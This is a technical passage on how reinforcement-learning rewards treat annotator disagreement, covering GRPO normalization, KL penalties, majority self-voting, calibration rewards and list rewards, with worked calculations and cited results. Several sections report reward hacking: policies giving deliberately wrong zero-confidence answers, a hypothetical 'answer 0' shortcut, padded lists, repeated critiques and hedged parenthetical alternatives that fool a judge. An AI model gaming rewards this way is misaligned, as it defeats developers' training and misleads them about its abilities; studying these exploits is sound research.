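In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that many recorded preferences are not stable attitudes. One annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another dataset, people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. When two prompts differed only in wording, the same person's ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

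Most of these answers were fairly consistent, but the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts an average of 13 points less harmful, so the inconsistencies did not cancel out. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Removing annotators at random would also reverse some close votes, so inconsistency may not account for the whole figure. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering would produce better reward models.

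### Asking the same person twice

The repeat test described earlier can also show how much of a split comes from lasting differences between people. On the 60/40 item, two randomly chosen people agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If everyone has a settled opinion, a person asked twice always gives the same answer. If each person instead chooses A with 60% probability each time, they repeat their answer only 52% of the time. Both cases produce the same vote shares, and so the same soft label.

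Let w be how often people repeat their own answer, and b how often two different people agree. The share of the variation in votes that comes from lasting differences between people is

(w − b)/(1 − b)

This ratio is 1 when all opinions are settled and 0 when everyone is equally undecided. In the four language tasks mentioned earlier, people contradicted themselves 25% of the time on average. At that rate, the ratio for the 60/40 item would be (0.75 − 0.52)/0.48 = 0.48, so about half of the variation would reflect lasting differences between people.

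The formula assumes the second answer is independent of the first, apart from the person's general leaning. People who remember their first answer may repeat it and seem more settled than they are, so researchers need to leave time between the questions. The 50 ratings per item that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski collected cannot replace this test, because a new group of undecided people would produce about the same split as the old one.

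An unstable answer can still contain information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on. They object to training on changes caused by wording or presentation order, and on answers from people who have no preference.

Repeating questions also fails to reveal differences in how annotators understand them. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative, and another emotionally supportive. Both would give consistent answers while judging different qualities. To find these differences, researchers have to ask annotators how they understood the criterion or compare their answers across many items.

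## What majority and vote-share rewards teach

A model trained on soft labels learns to predict the vote shares. Rewarding each answer with its vote share in reinforcement learning does not preserve the disagreement in this way. On the 60/40 item, A receives a reward of 0.6 and B receives 0.4, so the policy learns to give only A, as it would with a majority key.

### Paying each answer its share of the vote

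If the policy answers A with probability q, its average reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

A policy that copies the annotators and answers A 60% of the time earns 0.52, while one that always answers A earns 0.60. With a majority key of A, the average reward is q, the probability that the policy answers A, so it is also highest when the policy always answers A.

The cross-entropy loss would prevent this, because it grows without limit as the probability of B approaches zero. A reward depends only on the sampled answer, so the policy is not penalized for giving B zero probability.

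A developer could also pick one annotator at random for each group of responses and use that person's answer as the key. Answer A then gets a reward of 1 in 60% of groups and 0 in the rest, so the average reward is again 0.4 + 0.2q. All three rewards favour the same final policy, but they can push the model towards it with different strengths.

### What GRPO does with a close vote

The following comparison applies GRPO's formula to the 60/40 item. It is a calculation, not the result of an experiment.

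Dividing by the standard deviation hides how close the vote was, as with the posterior rewards described earlier. If four of eight responses are A and four are B, each A has an advantage of +1 and each B has −1, whether the rewards come from vote shares or a majority key.

This holds for any mix of the two answers. If a fraction f of the group answers A, the advantage of A is √((1 − f)/f), regardless of the difference between the two rewards. Some versions add a constant to the standard deviation, but it hardly matters. A constant of 0.0001 would change an advantage of +1 to +0.999.

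A 51/49 vote therefore pushes the policy as hard as a 98/2 vote, and only an exact tie has no effect. The 100 new votes on the parachute item described earlier split 50 to 50, so both answers would earn 0.5 and the item would not affect training. If one annotator had voted the other way, the item would have had the full effect.

Drawing one annotator per group favors A less strongly than a majority key does. In the evenly split group, A has an advantage of +1 when the chosen annotator prefers A and −1 otherwise, for an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. That is one fifth of A's advantage under a majority key, and the ratio is the same for any mix of A and B. In the theory of random errors, this corresponds to J = 0.2, so the policy still ends up always answering A but takes about five times as long. The developer has to draw a new annotator each time the item comes up, because reusing a single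 stored draw would make it a fixed key.

Some versions of GRPO subtract the mean reward but don't divide by the standard deviation. On the 60/40 item, A's advantage is then +0.1 with vote-share rewards, +0.5 with a majority key, and +0.1 on average with a random annotator. With vote-share rewards, the advantage on a 98/2 item would be +0.48, so clear items like this would count almost five times as much as the 60/40 item.

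Leaving out the division helps only if the training data contain both kinds of item. Many training runs use an adaptive optimiser, which rescales updates according to their recent size. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) points out that such an optimiser largely cancels a roughly constant reduction in update size. If every item split 60/40, the optimiser would undo most of the reduction that came from leaving out the division.

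### Three or more answers

With three answers, GRPO's division no longer erases everything that vote shares add. Suppose 50% of annotators choose A, 30% choose B and 20% choose C, and a group of nine contains three responses of each kind. The advantages are:

| Reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority key | +1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| Vote share | +1.34 | −0.27 | −1.07 |
| One random annotator, on average | +0.35 | −0.07 | −0.28 |

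The majority key gives B and C the same reward, while the vote-share reward gives B more than C. Training on vote share can make B more common for a while, because B has a positive advantage whenever the group's average reward is below 0.3. This happens when C answers outnumber A answers by more than two to one. As A becomes more common, the average rises above 0.3 and training makes B less common too, and the best policy is still to answer A every time.

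Without the division, the vote-share reward and the random annotator again give the same average advantages of +0.17 for A, −0.03 for B and −0.13 for C.

### How much a KL penalty preserves

A KL penalty can stop the policy before one answer takes over completely. Under the ideal solution given earlier, which weights each answer by e^(r/β), a policy whose reference model gives A and B equal probability ends up answering A this often:

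| Difference between the rewards for A and B | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (vote shares) | 55% | 88% |
| 0.41 (Bradley–Terry scores) | 60% | 98% |
| 1.00 (majority key) | 73% | over 99.9% |

When β is 1, Bradley–Terry scores reproduce the vote for any split, because their difference is the logarithm of the odds and e^(r/β) turns it back into the odds. With raw vote shares, no single β works for all items, because the 60/40 item would need a β of 0.49 and a 98/2 item would need 0.25.

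Dividing by the standard deviation upsets this balance. Suppose GRPO uses groups of eight, the reference policy picks each answer half the time, β is 1 and the penalty is applied exactly. The penalty and the vote-share reward then balance when the policy answers A about 91% of the time, whether people split 51/49 or 98/2. If a new random annotator scored each group instead, the policy would settle at about 59% on the 60/40 item, close to the real vote.

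An uneven reference model distorts the result even with ideal scores and β = 1. If the reference model answers A 90% of the time, the trained policy does so 93% of the time. If the reference model answers A 20% of the time, the trained policy does so 27% of the time, so it mostly gives the answer that most people reject.

### Preference collapse and a proposed remedy

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for training that leaves minority preferences with almost no probability. It begins with a 51/49 vote and a reward model that captures the split perfectly. Without a penalty, the best policy still gives only the majority's answer. Better data or a better reward model would not help, because the problem comes from what the training objective maximises.

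They then show that the usual KL penalty replaces this problem with the reference model's bias. If that model gives an answer almost no probability, the trained policy will also give it almost none, however many people prefer it. Using other common measures of distance from the reference model does not remove the bias.

Xiao and colleagues measured how uneven real reference models are by sampling two responses to each prompt and comparing their probabilities. One response often had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. The researchers suspect length is part of the reason. A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words or word pieces, so a long response is usually far less probable than a short one. Two wordings of the same opinion can therefore have very different probabilities, so a large gap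 between two responses is weak evidence that the model favours one opinion.

Their remedy drops the reference model and maximises the average of

r − ln π

where π is the policy's own probability for the response. The second term pays a bonus for rare responses. On the 60/40 item, give A a score of 0.41 and B a score of 0. When the policy answers A 60% of the time, A earns 0.41 + 0.51 = 0.92 and B earns 0 + 0.92 = 0.92, so the policy has no reason to shift in either direction. If A rises to 90%, it earns only 0.51, while B earns 2.30, and training pushes the policy back.

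In general, this objective equals a constant minus the KL divergence between the policy and the distribution that the scores imply, so it is highest when the two match. Xiao and colleagues also prove that no other smooth penalty on the policy's probabilities produces this match for every set of scores, apart from added terms that don't affect the optimum. The bonus resembles the entropy bonus that other reinforcement learning methods use to encourage variety, but its weight must be exactly 1. Xiao and colleagues want the policy to match that distribution only on prompts where the answer depends on opinion, since on an arithmetic problem it should give the right answer.

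A policy can also match responses without matching opinions. Suppose B can be worded in ten ways and A in one, and each wording keeps its answer's earlier score. Each wording of B then gets two thirds of A's probability, so the policy answers A only 13% of the time. A developer who wants a 60/40 split between opinions would have to group the wordings by opinion first.

The basic method also produced unreadable text, because it leaves some probability on every meaningless string, and these vastly outnumber sensible ones. Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when text is predictable to a model. For the small model OPT-1.3B, perplexity exceeded 2,300, compared with about 7 under the usual KL penalty. They therefore applied the matching term only to responses with a high enough probability under the reference model, and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

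They tested this version on OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, using a public dataset of human preferences. For each pair of responses, they measured how far the policy's relative probabilities were from the reward model's preference, with 0 meaning a perfect match. The distance fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT.

Llama's 29% reduction came at β = 1, where the usual method did worst. At β = 0.1, the distance fell only about 13%, from 1.53 to 1.33. In the run with the 29% reduction, average response length grew from 108 to 254 tokens, and measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the matching term is meant to encourage variety. The study compared the policies with a reward model, not with people's votes, so it doesn't show that either policy reproduced human disagreement.

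### When the policy casts the votes

A policy can also supply the votes itself. In majority-vote self-training, often known as test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the policy answers a question many times, and its most common final answer becomes the answer key. Responses that match it get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The method needs no human labels, so developers can use it on questions that nobody has answered.

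It can work well at first. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, report accuracy before and after training on the test questions, without their answers:

| Model | MATH-500, before | After | AIME 2024, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.7% | 73.0% | 7.7% | 15.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 4.4% | 40.0% | 0.8% | 7.5% |
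| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.9% | 61.6% | 6.0% | 13.3% |

Some of this gain needs no new knowledge. If a policy answers a question correctly 60% of the time and its wrong answers are scattered, the most common answer among many samples will nearly always be the right one. Training the policy to give that right answer every time raises its accuracy on the question from 60% to 100%.

The same process can make a wrong answer permanent. Suppose the policy gives one wrong answer 50% of the time, the right answer 30% and a third answer 20%. The wrong answer will usually win the vote, so training makes it more common and more likely to win the next one. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that this reward pushes the probability of the policy's most likely answer to a question towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. A KL penalty would stop the probability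 somewhat short of 1.

They also describe an extreme shortcut in which a policy answers "0" to every mathematics problem. Such a policy would win every vote and earn the maximum reward without solving anything. They present this as a hypothetical example, not the result of a training run.

Training runs do collapse in a similar way. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. Only models with extra training in mathematics improved reliably under majority voting, though a small Llama model also improved if it first learned from worked reasoning, and improved more if it had trained on additional mathematical text before that. Unlike Liao and colleagues, the study found no lasting benefit for ordinary Llama models, but it tested them on new questions rather than the training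 questions.

The theoretical risk does not always show up in final scores. In the comparison by Zhang, Yao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 67.8% on MATH-500 after majority-vote training and 67.4% after GRPO with correct keys. But their training plots show majority-vote rewards becoming unreliable as training continued.

Outside evidence can break the loop. Liao and colleagues tested the tool-weighted vote described earlier, in which a program's calculations give some responses more votes. Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8% on AIME 2024 with this method, compared with 15.8% with ordinary votes. No calculation could provide such evidence for a contested question of taste, so a developer would need people's judgments instead.

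### Hard and soft self-votes

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of turning the policy's votes into rewards. A hard vote gives a reward of 1 to the most common answer and 0 to all others. A soft vote gives each response a reward equal to the share of the group that gave the same answer, so the right answer still gets some reward when another answer is more common.

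They measure the error of a reward as its average distance from the correct reward, which is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. Let pₜ be the share of responses with the true answer, pₘ the share with the most common answer, and pⱼ the share with answer j. When the most common answer is wrong, the errors are

hard: pₘ + pₜ

soft: pₜ(1 − pₜ) + Σ pⱼ², summed over the wrong answers

Tan and colleagues state that the soft vote has a smaller error than the hard vote if the true answer is the second most common. In the example with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the hard error is 0.80 and the soft error is 0.50. The formulas imply, more generally, that the soft error is smaller whenever a wrong answer wins and the true answer appears at all, because no wrong answer is more common than the winner.

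When the majority is right, the hard vote is better because its error is zero. With the same three shares but the true answer at 50%, the soft error is 0.38. If the policy's votes always split this way, soft votes would have a lower average error than hard votes only if the majority was wrong on more than 56% of questions.

A smaller reward error may also barely change what the policy learns. In the same example, GRPO gives the winning wrong answer an advantage of +1.00 with hard votes and +0.96 with soft ones. The right answer gets −1.00 and −0.64. Soft votes slow the loss of the right answer but still reinforce the wrong one. When the policy gives only two distinct answers, the division makes the hard and soft updates identical, as it did with human votes.

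Soft votes help more when most wrong answers are scattered. Suppose one wrong answer has 30% of the votes, the right answer has 25%, and nine others have 5% each. The right answer then has an advantage of −0.65 with hard votes and +0.65 with soft votes. With soft votes, it becomes more common at first, but the leading wrong answer has a larger advantage of +1.09 and will eventually replace it unless training on other questions prevents this.

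In arithmetic experiments, Tan and colleagues found that both kinds of self-vote accumulated errors and increasingly rewarded wrong responses. Their own method pools the votes of several policies and mixes hard and soft rewards, giving the hard vote more weight when the pool's confidence is high. It improved results by 6.2% over the best method that relied on a single policy's own rewards, and came within 3.6% of training with verified answers.

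*RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses every answer the policy gives as an answer key. It calculates GRPO's advantages for each key, then combines the losses with weights that depend on how common each answer was. Because the weights are applied after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the division can't cancel them. If a group split 60/40 and the weights were simply 0.6 and 0.4, the combined push would be one fifth of a hard vote's, the same as drawing a random annotator. The actual weights follow a curve, so the fraction differs.

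Their method also penalises all responses to a question if no answer gets enough votes, and gives less weight to questions on which the starting model was inconsistent. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 14,000 mathematics problems and averaged its scores on six tests:

| Training reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 38.0% |
| Majority self-vote | 42.2% |
| *RESTRAIN* | 51.0% |
| Correct answer keys | 51.4% |

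These results reflect all three changes, so they do not show how much the weighted answers contributed. About two fifths of the advantage over the majority self-vote came from one test of science and mathematics knowledge. On a second model, *RESTRAIN* scored 35.8%, compared with 30.6% for the majority self-vote and 39.6% for correct keys.

### Why wrong votes can still give useful updates

The argument that self-votes entrench wrong answers considers one question at a time. Wilson and colleagues argue that this misses most of what happens in training, because each update combines many questions and changes parameters they all share. They estimate that with batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the policy's output on that question.

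A wrong key therefore does lasting damage only if it pushes in the same direction as other wrong keys. If 100 questions each contribute a push of equal size, the total is 100 times as large as one push when they all point the same way, but only about 10 times as large when their directions are unrelated. In a large enough batch, a direction shared by the correct keys will outweigh scattered errors, even if many keys are wrong.

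To test this, Wilson and colleagues calculated the updates that different rewards would produce from the same responses. They compared each with the update from correct keys and adjusted for the limited number of questions. A score of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite directions. Majority self-votes scored 1, within the margin of error, on all five models they tested. The results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base show why the pattern of errors matters more than their number:

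| Reward | Responses with the wrong reward | Direction score |
|---|---|---|
| Majority self-vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Answer of one random response as the key | 18.9% | 0.96 |
| Correct rewards, flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Correct rewards, flipped according to length | 9.7% | 0.77 |
| Correct rewards, flipped according to length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Correct rewards, flipped according to length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

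The score of 1.01 reflects sampling error, since the true value cannot exceed 1. The length rule took the reward away from the longest right responses and gave it to the shortest wrong ones. In this direct comparison of errors in answer keys, consistent errors that affected a tenth of the rewards changed the direction of the update, while random errors in a fifth of them did not.

The table also bears on soft votes, because using one random response's answer as the key gives each answer its vote share as a reward on average. Without GRPO's division, the expected update is the same as a soft vote's. This method's direction score was slightly lower than the majority vote's because it favours common answers on every question, including those where the majority is right. This fits the error formulas of Tan and colleagues, since majorities were usually right in this test.

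Wilson and colleagues also found that learning can carry over to questions with wrong majorities. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard test problems. After 20 steps of self-vote training on other problems, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as they would expect from drawing new samples without training.

### How the gains and the collapse fit together

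The two accounts describe different stages and conditions of training. Wilson and colleagues measured gains within 20 steps of 256 questions each, or about 5,100 questions from a set of 29,000. The Qwen model that collapsed on science questions trained on only 1,024 questions. If its batches held 64 questions, as in the study's smallest-data runs, it had seen each question about 31 times by step 500. With that much repetition, a wrong answer key can reinforce the same answer many times. This could explain the different results, but it remains untested because the two runs also used different models and subjects.

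When the policy answers a question consistently, that question drops out of the update. Yu and colleagues found that a majority's accuracy drops sharply when the majority is small, so the questions that still get mixed answers are more likely to have a wrong majority. The correct signal that offsets the errors may therefore weaken as training continues.

A collapse into one output is also an error shared across problems. If the policy habitually answers "0", that answer wins the vote on every problem. Larger batches would not cancel the error, since the policy would earn reward for it on every question in the batch. The result from early training does not rule out such a habit later.

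Wilson and colleagues caution that similar early updates can still lead to different results. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with self-votes and to 84.5% with correct keys. Over nine steps, the errors also accumulated slightly faster than if each step's error were unrelated to the last. The researchers expect self-votes to do worst when a model has the same misconception about many questions or sees the same questions repeatedly, so they recommend fresh, varied questions and votes from the current policy.

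On contested items, self-votes replace the annotators' preferences with the policy's own. If a policy initially answers A 45% of the time on the 60/40 item, a vote among 64 samples will favour B about three quarters of the time. Training will then tend to make B more common, although most people prefer A.

Whether such pushes cancel across items depends on what the policy's preferences have in common. Wrong answers to different mathematics problems may share little, but a preference for longer replies or a cautious tone can apply to almost any prompt. The reward model that Wilson and colleagues tested had a general preference like this, and its direction score on mathematics was 0.98, measurably below 1. They did not test questions of taste, where there is no correct update to compare with and a shared preference could decide most of the votes.

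## Rewards for stated probabilities and for sets of answers

The rewards in the previous section push a policy towards one answer partly because each response contains only one. A developer can instead ask for a confidence along with the answer, a list of answers, or a probability for every option, and score the whole response. A single response can then report a 60/40 split. But the highest-scoring response depends on which of these rewards is used, and it does not always report the disagreement accurately.

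### Scoring a stated confidence

A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring stated probabilities under which reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score. A common example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected score is

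p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on q, so the score is lowest when q = p.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, turned this into a reward called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The policy writes its reasoning, an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, and receives

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 if it does not. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one −q². An ordinary reward pays a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer and charges nothing for a confident mistake. RLCR removes that incentive to guess confidently.

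A policy that states the true probability p that its answer matches the key earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so its best answer is still the one most likely to match. Suppose the key for the 60/40 item is the answer of an annotator drawn at random each time. Answering A with a confidence of 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, and answering B with a confidence of 0.4 earns 0.16. Answering A with complete confidence earns only 0.20. The policy still always answers A, but it reports a 40% chance that A won't match the key.

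If the key is always the majority label, answering A with a confidence of 1 earns the full reward of 1. Over many similar items, each with a key from five annotators, the best confidence is 0.68, which is the chance, calculated earlier, that A wins the vote. With 100 annotators per item, it is 0.97. Calibrating to a majority key therefore teaches the policy to be certain about contested items, and a larger panel makes it more certain.

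Stated confidence is also ambiguous, since 0.6 may mean that the policy is unsure of a fact or that people disagree. Damani and colleagues note that their result does not distinguish between the two.

RLCR still rewards a policy for learning the annotators' habits. In the earlier example where 80% of the keys contained the longer answer, always choosing that answer with a confidence of 0.8 earns 0.64 on average, while choosing at random with a confidence of 0.5 earns 0.25.

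### How GRPO can undo the scoring rule

Dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the incentive to state the true probability. Suppose all eight responses to the 60/40 item answer A, four with a confidence of 0.6 and four with 0.9, and one random annotator supplies the key:

| | Confidence 0.6 | Confidence 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward if the annotator prefers A | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Reward if the annotator prefers B | −0.36 | −0.81 |
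| Average reward | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Average advantage after division | −0.20 | +0.20 |

The overconfident responses earn less on average. But the division turns every difference within a group into +1 or −1, so a small gain counts as much as a large loss. Because the more confident responses earn the higher reward 60% of the time, training raises confidence.

Damani and colleagues left out the division because they thought this might help on badly miscalibrated examples. The calculation suggests that leaving it out is essential on contested items. But the calculation covers only groups in which every response gives the same answer, and no experiment described here tested it.

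### Results with RLCR

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so low confidence was often warranted. Calibration error in the table below is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence.

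| | Ordinary reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error on HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy on six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error on six other datasets | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Prompting the ordinary policy to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

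A low calibration error is weak evidence that a policy's stated confidences distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A policy that was right 62% of the time and stated 62% for every question would have no calibration error. Its Brier score would be 0.24, only slightly worse than the RLCR policy's 0.21. The RLCR policy's confidences varied between questions, but they gave only modest information about which answers were right.

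*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) tested RLCR again on mathematics and found a larger drop in accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 56.9% with an ordinary reward to 54.8% with RLCR, and a Llama model fell from 59.5% to 52.1%. On other kinds of task, models trained with RLCR had calibration errors of 0.20 and 0.28.

Under their own reward, the policy also states its confidence in its reasoning. The reward penalizes any difference between the two confidences when the answer is right, and penalizes confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. This reduced the calibration errors on other tasks to 0.16 and 0.19, and recovered part or most of the lost accuracy on mathematics.

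However, the extra penalties stop the reward from being a proper scoring rule. If both penalties have a weight of 1, the best confidence for A on the 60/40 item is 0.48 instead of 0.6. Smaller weights would distort it less. The method may therefore reduce overconfidence partly by rewarding the policy for understating its confidence, which would make a contested item look more evenly split than it is.

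### When a deliberate wrong answer pays

A reward based on the Brier score alone favours deliberate mistakes. Answering A with a confidence of 0.6 earns −0.24 on average, but an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns 0. When Damani and colleagues trained an already accurate policy on this reward, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

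RLCR removes this exploit by adding a reward of 1 for a right answer. At the same stated confidence, the Brier score penalises a right answer by at most 1 more than a wrong one, so being right never lowers the total reward.

No fixed bonus can do the same for the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule. Its penalty is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. As q approaches zero, the penalty for a right answer grows without limit. A policy that makes a real attempt at a hard question and reports a low chance of success may therefore be penalized for succeeding. It can avoid that risk by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

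On the 60/40 item, answering A with a confidence of 0.6 earns 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, which is less than the 0 earned by a deliberate mistake. With a bonus of 1, an attempt earns more on average than a deliberate mistake only if its chance of success is above about 65%. A bonus of 5 lowers that threshold to about 2%, but no finite bonus removes it.

Damani and colleagues showed this in a small prediction task. The policy saw up to five draws from five options with hidden probabilities and had to predict the next draw. This resembles predicting a randomly chosen annotator's label for a contested item, since reasoning can't make the outcome certain. The prompt also allowed an answer of −1 with zero confidence. With the logarithmic score, the policy gave that answer almost every time and was never right, while with the Brier score it was right 34.4% of the time.

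The logarithmic score did not cause a collapse on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5% and calibration error was 0.07. Damani and colleagues think the exploit depends on the data and model size. The prompt may matter too, because it described the exploit in the prediction task, while on HotpotQA the policy would have had to find it by chance.

Developers can also keep the confidence score from affecting the answer. When Damani and colleagues applied a Brier reward only to the text after the answer, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and calibration error was 0.08. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoided reinforcement learning and trained models directly on the Brier score of their stated percentages. On HotpotQA, this reduced calibration error from 0.48 to 0.04 for a Llama model, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for a Qwen model.

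### Charging for the policy's own probability

RLCR reports disagreement but still leads the policy to give only A. *SanSi* (2026), which trains a model to choose among given options, describes a reward that can preserve variety in the answers themselves. It subtracts the probability that the model gave to the option it chose:

reward = c − probability of the chosen option

Suppose a random annotator supplies the answer key for the 60/40 item and the policy chooses A 60% of the time. Choosing A then earns 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 on average, and choosing B earns 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, so on average training doesn't change the proportions. If A rises to 90%, choosing A earns 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 and choosing B earns 0.4 − 0.1 = +0.3, which moves the policy back toward 60%. *SanSi* shows that the average update follows the Brier score.

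In three runs, this reward gave accuracies of 71.6% to 71.7%, compared with 71.3% to 72.6% for supervised training, and its calibration error was lower each time. Like the bonus for rare responses proposed by Xiao and colleagues, it keeps the model from settling on a single answer. In free text, it would face the same difficulty with opinions that can be worded in many ways.

### Rewarding a list of answers

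*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trained policies to give several answers at once. The reward is the number of listed answers that match the answer key. The prompt sets how many answers to list, and a list with duplicates earns nothing.

If a random annotator supplies the answer key for the 60/40 item, a list containing A and B always earns 1, while A alone earns 0.6 on average, so training does not push the policy to drop the minority's answer. But the list does not show how many people hold each view.

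Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give lists of three answers on three datasets. DDXPlus contains medical cases with several plausible diagnoses. HotpotQA, again with paragraphs removed, has one accepted answer per question. MBPP contains short programming tasks that many different programs can solve. They compared the lists with three separate responses from a policy trained to give one answer.

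On DDXPlus, coverage rose from 0.62 to 0.79, but the accuracy of the top answer fell from 50% to 42%. These coverage figures make sense only as the number of correct diagnoses per list, although the paper's formula defines coverage as the share of listed answers that are correct. If 79% of the listed diagnoses were correct, the top one could hardly be correct only 42% of the time.

This trade would help a doctor who wants a list of possibilities to investigate, but not someone who reads only the first diagnosis. The top answer seems to have become less accurate because the policy was writing a list, not because of the new reward. When the researchers asked the single-answer policy for a list, its first diagnosis was also right 42% of the time. Its coverage was 0.67, so training on the list reward improved the rest of the list.

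Coverage rose on the other datasets without lowering top-answer accuracy. On HotpotQA, coverage rose from 0.17 to 0.27 while top-answer accuracy stayed at 19%. On MBPP, coverage rose from 0.98 to 1.35 and top-answer accuracy rose from 29% to 49%.

### Padding the list

Because a wrong entry carries no penalty, the policy maximizes its reward by filling every place on the list, even when it assigns a high probability to only one answer. Fixing the length at three limits the padding, but a settled question then gets as many answers as a contested one. If the policy could choose the length, it would get the highest reward by listing every answer it could generate. In a test of different lengths on the medical cases, the reported coverage fell from 0.78 for lists of two to 0.62 for lists of five. These figures appear to be the share of entries that were correct, in which case longer lists contained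 more correct diagnoses but also more wrong ones.

Training runs have produced padding of this kind. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that wrote critiques of responses and earned reward for covering the points people had made. It learned to write far too many critiques, which raised its training reward but lowered its benchmark results. The researchers switched to a measure that also penalises irrelevant points. Later in training, the model repeated identical critiques, so they told the judge to check for repetition.

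A ban on duplicates does not stop a policy from rewording the same answer. In one example from Puri and colleagues, the task was to check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. Two of the three listed programs convert the numbers to text and compare the lengths, differing only in which intermediate result they store. The variety measure counts these two as different because their code is structured differently. Some of the gain on MBPP may therefore come from writing one solution several ways.

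A penalty for wrong entries would discourage padding. If a right entry adds 1 to the reward and a wrong one subtracts x, listing an answer raises the expected reward only if its chance of matching the key is above x/(1 + x). With x = 0.5, the threshold is one third, so the list for the 60/40 item would keep both A and B but leave out an answer that only 5% of annotators give.

Puri and colleagues tested a different remedy, in which the policy gives each listed answer a confidence and the reward subtracts the average Brier score. Padding still doesn't lower the reward, but the reward is highest when the policy gives the padding zero confidence, so a reader can ignore it. If a randomly chosen annotator supplies the label, the best list for the 60/40 item is A with 0.6 and B with 0.4, which matches the vote. If the key is the majority answer, the best list is A with 1 and B with 0.

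In practice, the policy tended to make its confidences add up to 1, even on HotpotQA, where its list contained the right answer less than 30% of the time. Such a policy may describe a question it cannot answer in the same way as one on which people disagree.

### Hedging inside one answer

A policy can also give several answers where one is expected. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained a policy to write the next turn of a conversation, with a small language model as the judge. Among other exploits, the policy learned to put alternative lines of dialogue in parentheses. These exploits worked less well on a stronger judge not used in training.

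On the 60/40 item, "A, although many people would say B" might satisfy a lenient judge whether the answer key lists A or B. This response would be useful to somebody who asked what people think, but evasive if they needed a decision. A verifier that accepts any response containing the key's answer rewards it in both cases. Requiring one final answer removes the hedge but also hides the disagreement. Requiring probabilities that add up to 1 lets the policy mention both answers without receiving full credit for each.

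### Matching the annotators' votes

A developer who has kept all the votes can compare the policy's stated probabilities with them directly. In *SHALA-LLM*, the policy writes a probability for every label and receives

reward = H × (1 − D)

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the stated probabilities and the vote shares. It is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they have no label in common. H measures how divided the vote was, from 0 for a unanimous vote to 1 for an even split among all the labels.

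The study compared this with a majority-label reward equal to the probability that the policy states for the winning label. That reward is highest at 100%, however close the vote was. The results for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on the two inference datasets in ChaosNLI, each with 100 votes per item, were:

| | Distance from the votes | Majority label predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.375 | 60.3% |
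| Majority-label reward | 0.477 | 69.9% |
| New reward without H | 0.192 | 73.6% |
| New reward with H | 0.181 | 76.8% |

The majority-label reward made the policy better at predicting the winning label but worse at describing how the vote split than before training. The new reward improved both. The distance under the new reward is still well above the 0.06 to 0.07 that Nie and colleagues found between two groups of people.

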